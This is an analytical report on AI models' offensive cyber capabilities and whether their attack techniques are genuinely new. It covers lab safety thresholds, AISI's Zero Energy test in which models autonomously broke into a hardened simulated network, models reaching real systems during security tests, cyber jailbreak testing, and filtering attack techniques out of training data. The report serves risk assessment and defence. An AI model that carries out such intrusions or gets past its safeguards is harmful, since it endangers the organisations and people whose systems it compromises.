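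The ledger's documents are more informative than a bare exploit. According to Anthropic, they include the flaw's location, the time of discovery, severity ratings, technical details and reproduction steps. It does not list a transcript or the results of a prior-art search. Anthropic could add hashes of both. A hash of the transcript would let Anthropic prove later that nobody had edited it after the flaw became famous, although the transcript would still have to be genuine when Anthropic hashed it.

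Outside experts can use the same method. Someone who knows an unpublished technique can post a hash of their notes today and reveal the notes if a model's developer later announces the technique as new. This would let them prove they already knew it without disclosing it in the meantime.

### What a report should state

No publication discussed here does all of the following, but each item except the first has a precedent in at least one.

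- **The claim.** Say whether the flaw, the combination, the technique or the class is supposed to be new, and whether it is new to the model or to the world.
- **The search.** Name the closest prior art and say where people looked for it, as Calif did when it named the three QEMU exploits it had compared with Claude's.
- **The reviewers.** Identify them, state any interest they have in the result, and publish their remarks, as OpenAI did for the Erdős conjecture in May 2026.
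- **The model's sources.** List the files, papers and web access that the model had during the work, and publish the transcript if it is safe to do so.
- **Human help.** Report the prompts and hints, including short ones such as the four-word hint that Calif gave Claude.
- **The failures.** Give the number of attempts and the total cost, as Anthropic did for its thousand runs on OpenBSD.
- **Anything withheld.** Post a hash, set a date for releasing the file, and keep to it or explain the delay.

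## Does it matter for risk whether a technique is new?

Checking whether a technique is new takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to ask which decisions depend on the answer. AI companies have had to take a position on this in their safety frameworks, the policies that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra precautions.

### Novelty in the companies' thresholds

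Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the highest cyber rating, Critical, in two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity level and develop working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. Or, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target using "novel strategies".

A model could qualify through zero-days without using any new technique, because an exploit for an unreported flaw can consist entirely of textbook steps. It would need only unreported flaws to exploit, but it would have to find them in many well-defended systems.

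The alternative does require something "novel", but the definition doesn't specify how novel. The most natural reading is that the model has to work out its own plan for the target instead of following a published one, which is roughly a new combination. If any new plan counts, the word adds nothing, because a plan for breaking into a network that nobody has attacked before is new by definition, as Heelan said of exploits for unknown flaws. If the word means a new technique, OpenAI would have to search for prior art before giving a model the rating on this ground.

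OpenAI's next level down is High. Under the company's 2025 definition, a model qualified as High if it removed the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, whether or not its methods were new.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also focused on results. A model reached its cyber threshold if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under review, with discovering new chains of zero-day exploits as one example. Both companies revise these documents regularly, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

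Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out the Critical level. If a company takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a level, reasonable doubt is enough to trigger them, and nobody has to prove that a model's strategy is novel.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's Zero Energy test is directly relevant to the second way of reaching Critical. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI staff had planted a weak route in each earlier simulated network, so a model that succeeded might only have found what a person had already thought of. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route and had been through threat modelling and a security design review. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's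 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

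The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team monitoring it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked any patches released from September 2026 onwards. Some of the network's flaws could therefore have been public by the November test, but the models had no internet access to look them up.

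AISI says that both models carried out "original and experimental security research" (quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI means that the models treated the network as an open problem by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before.

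This description of how the models worked is good evidence against simple recall, because a model that could recall a complete route would need little experimentation. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques, but AISI compares what they did with what earlier models did, not with published attacks.

AISI says the result supports the Critical rating because the models, given only a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. There is strong evidence that the models worked independently, but weaker evidence that the target was hardened, because it had no defenders and the models were given a head start. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in FrontierCyber. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes were against one network, so they show that it is reliable there, but not that it could break into many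 others. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the model might achieve more with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering it.

If someone later found every step of these attacks in old conference talks, the claim of novelty would be much weaker. But the attacks would still have compromised the network at a median cost of $168, and a company with a similar network would be in just as much danger.

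### The case that novelty matters little

Attackers who use AI seem to be doing well enough with old methods. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the agency says "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers run publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. AI gives them speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

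Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made the same argument three weeks earlier. In a speech reported in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne said the danger arose because models can find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Most human attackers don't invent techniques. The incidents of summer 2026, when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, also mostly involved basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

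Some simple arithmetic shows why cost can matter more than invention. A criminal who wants to make money has a reason to attack a target when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the criminal would gain and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that known techniques work 10% of the time and an attempt costs $10,000 in skilled labour. Only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If a model cuts the cost to $200, every target worth more than $2,000 becomes worth attacking, including a great many small businesses. A new technique that always worked, but still cost $10,000, would lower the limit only to $10,000, because p cannot rise above 100%.

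The NCSC's statements are weaker evidence about the future than about the present. They are not counts of attacks, and they depend on organisations noticing and reporting an attack, which is harder if the method is unfamiliar. What officials reported also changed quickly. In September they had not yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches, but by late November they had seen a marked rise in attacks.

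Most importantly, the attackers in these reports were mostly not using models like GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI restricts the version with fewer refusals to approved users. Anyone can download open models and run them without such controls, but AISI found in 2026 that two leading ones only matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models would reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. A week after saying that attackers were exploiting nothing new, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are consistent because the first is about what attackers are doing and the second is about what the best models can do.

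### The case that it matters

The same calculation gives a different result for a well-defended target. If known techniques work against it only once in 10,000 attempts, a new one that works once in ten raises the chance of success a thousandfold. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $200 gives the attacker only fifty times as many attempts for the same money. So novelty should matter most for the best-defended systems, such as power grids, banks and the isolated environments in which companies test their own models.

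Many defences depend on knowing what attackers do. Security software looks for patterns from earlier attacks, defenders check for gaps using catalogues of known techniques, and investigators identify hacking groups partly by their habits. These methods may not work against a technique that nobody has described. Other defences depend less on recognising the attack, such as limiting what each account can do or dividing a network so that one stolen password doesn't open everything. Zero Energy had controls of this kind and the models still got through, although nobody knows how the models would have done against a security team.

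Tests have a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory could explain some of that gap, as could harder flaws or less familiar code. Here the older test overstated how well the model handled new flaws. A test can also understate a model's ability, which is more dangerous, if it checks only for routes its designers know about and the model succeeds by another. ExploitGym would have missed many successes if it had checked only whether agents used the supplied flaw.

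The same goes for safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but tests can include only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. OpenAI also monitors accounts for signs of misuse, which may catch an attacker who uses an unfamiliar jailbreak.

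Novelty matters in a different way if a developer uses its absence to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 AISI published a template for one kind, an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A developer who accepted that a model knew many attacks, but thought it could only repeat them, might argue as follows:

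1. The model can use only documented techniques.
2. The defences stop every documented technique.
3. So the model cannot get past the defences.

One counterexample would refute step 1, and the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES appear to be two. But the argument would fail even if no model ever invented a technique, because step 2 was false for the internet as a whole long before language models existed. The organisations in the NCSC's reports fell victim to weaknesses that were already well known.

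Closing every documented way out is more plausible for a single system that a few people control completely, such as a sealed container for testing a model. Everything would then depend on step 1, which would be unwise to rely on.

So far, though, the models' most original work has done little direct harm. The Möbius Bridge needs more data than anyone could collect, and HAWK was not yet in use. Mythos Preview's unpublished route for CVE-2023-6702 exploited a flaw that Google had already fixed. Meanwhile, attackers are breaking into real companies with old methods, so an attack's originality is a poor guide to how much damage it can do now.

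Novelty may be a better guide to later damage. A new technique works against every system that shares the weakness, and anyone can copy it once it becomes public. Return-oriented programming was a research result in 2007, and today a model can use it as a routine step. A new technique can also have large consequences without any victims. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK as soon as they had confirmed the attack on it.

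### How new does it have to be?

People who disagree about whether novelty matters are often thinking of different decisions. Many decisions require much less than a new technique.

| Decision | What it depends on | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly should a company install patches? | How cheaply models can exploit published flaws | None |
| How many bug reports should a software project prepare for? | How many unreported flaws models can find | New instances |
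| Does a network built to standard practice also need people watching it? | Whether a model can plan its own way in | New combinations |
| Does a cipher or a mitigation still have enough safety margin? | Whether a model can beat the best published attack | New techniques |
| Does a checklist of known kinds of weakness still cover the threat? | Whether models find kinds that nobody has named | New classes |

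A company deciding how fast to patch doesn't need to wait for specialists to agree on whether Mythos Preview is creative. Novelty does matter to a standards body choosing a cipher, because designers set the safety margin by estimating how much computation the best known attacks require. A better technique can reduce that margin for every user at once, even if the attack is still impractical to run.

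To meet OpenAI's Critical rating, a model must produce new instances across many systems or, on the most natural reading, a new combination against a hardened system. Zero Energy can therefore support the rating without showing that either model invented a technique. If OpenAI meant to require a new technique, the rating would need evidence of one, which the test was not designed to provide.

All the decisions in the table concern whether a technique is new to the world or to the people defending a system. Whether it is new to the model matters to a developer who removes documents about dangerous techniques from the training data, hoping the model will then be unable to use those techniques. AISI found such filtering effective for open models that work with proteins, though further training might undo it.

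Filtering attack techniques out of a model's training data could fail if the model can work them out from ordinary programming knowledge. A model that reinvented return-oriented programming this way would have got past the filter, even though the technique was already known.
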